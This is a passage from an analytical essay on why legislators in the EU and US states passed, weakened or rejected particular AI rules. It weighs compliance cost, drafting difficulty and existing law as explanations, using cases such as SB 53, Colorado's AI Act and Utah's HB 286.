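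But companies don't always get what they want. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, but the moratorium still lost 99–1. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI law even though an industry association had asked him to veto it. The industry is also divided, with Anthropic supporting the stricter laws in California and New York.

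Cost explains more of the decisions, as the table suggests.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Who would bear most of the cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | People in the images | Makers of such apps, and chatbot companies without safeguards | Passed |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | People whom faulty systems would harm | Companies in many industries | Postponed |
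| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | People whom AI systems would treat unfairly | Companies in many industries | Weakened |
| California's SB 53 | Potential victims of a catastrophe | A few large developers | Passed |
| Utah's HB 286 | Potential victims of a catastrophe, and children | A few large developers | Failed |

Legislators postponed or weakened the two rules that would burden the most companies. They passed the EU ban and SB 53, which burden few companies, although the EU ban protects victims who are easy to identify and SB 53 protects people who may never be in danger. If legislators mainly discounted abstract harms, SB 53 should have met more resistance than Colorado's law. The Utah bill is the exception, and the White House intervened in that case. These five cases were chosen for their interest and can't prove a general rule, but they fit an explanation based on the cost to companies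 better than one based on how abstract the harm is.

The industry's estimates of these costs are less reliable. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the Computer & Communications Industry Association's claim that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. A legislator who believed the figure might support a rollback and still care a great deal about the people at risk.

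Rules about some harms are also easier to draft. Most people would recognise a sexual image made without the subject's consent, whereas experts disagree about when a model becomes dangerous. But the European ban also covers companies that sell an AI system without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), so someone will have to decide what is reasonable. In Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act, legislators worked around the disagreement about dangerous models by using the amount of computation as a rough measure of danger. Utah's bill also left each company to write its own safety plan. The difficulty of drafting rules about catastrophe may therefore make them weaker without preventing them.

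Existing law makes some harms easier to legislate against, regardless of how vivid they are. Sexual images of children were illegal long before AI could make them, so a legislator who bans the AI version is extending a judgment that nearly everyone shares. No comparable law sets an acceptable level of catastrophic risk for developers.

None of these four explanations fully accounts for the child safety exemption in Trump's order. State child safety rules can be expensive for technology companies and hard to write, and companies have lobbied against many of them. The exemption is the clearest sign in these decisions that officials treat harm to children as special. But the Senate had already rejected the moratorium after a bereaved mother and a prominent Republican campaigned against it. An official who expected the same fight again would have added the exemption even if he weighed all expected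 deaths equally.
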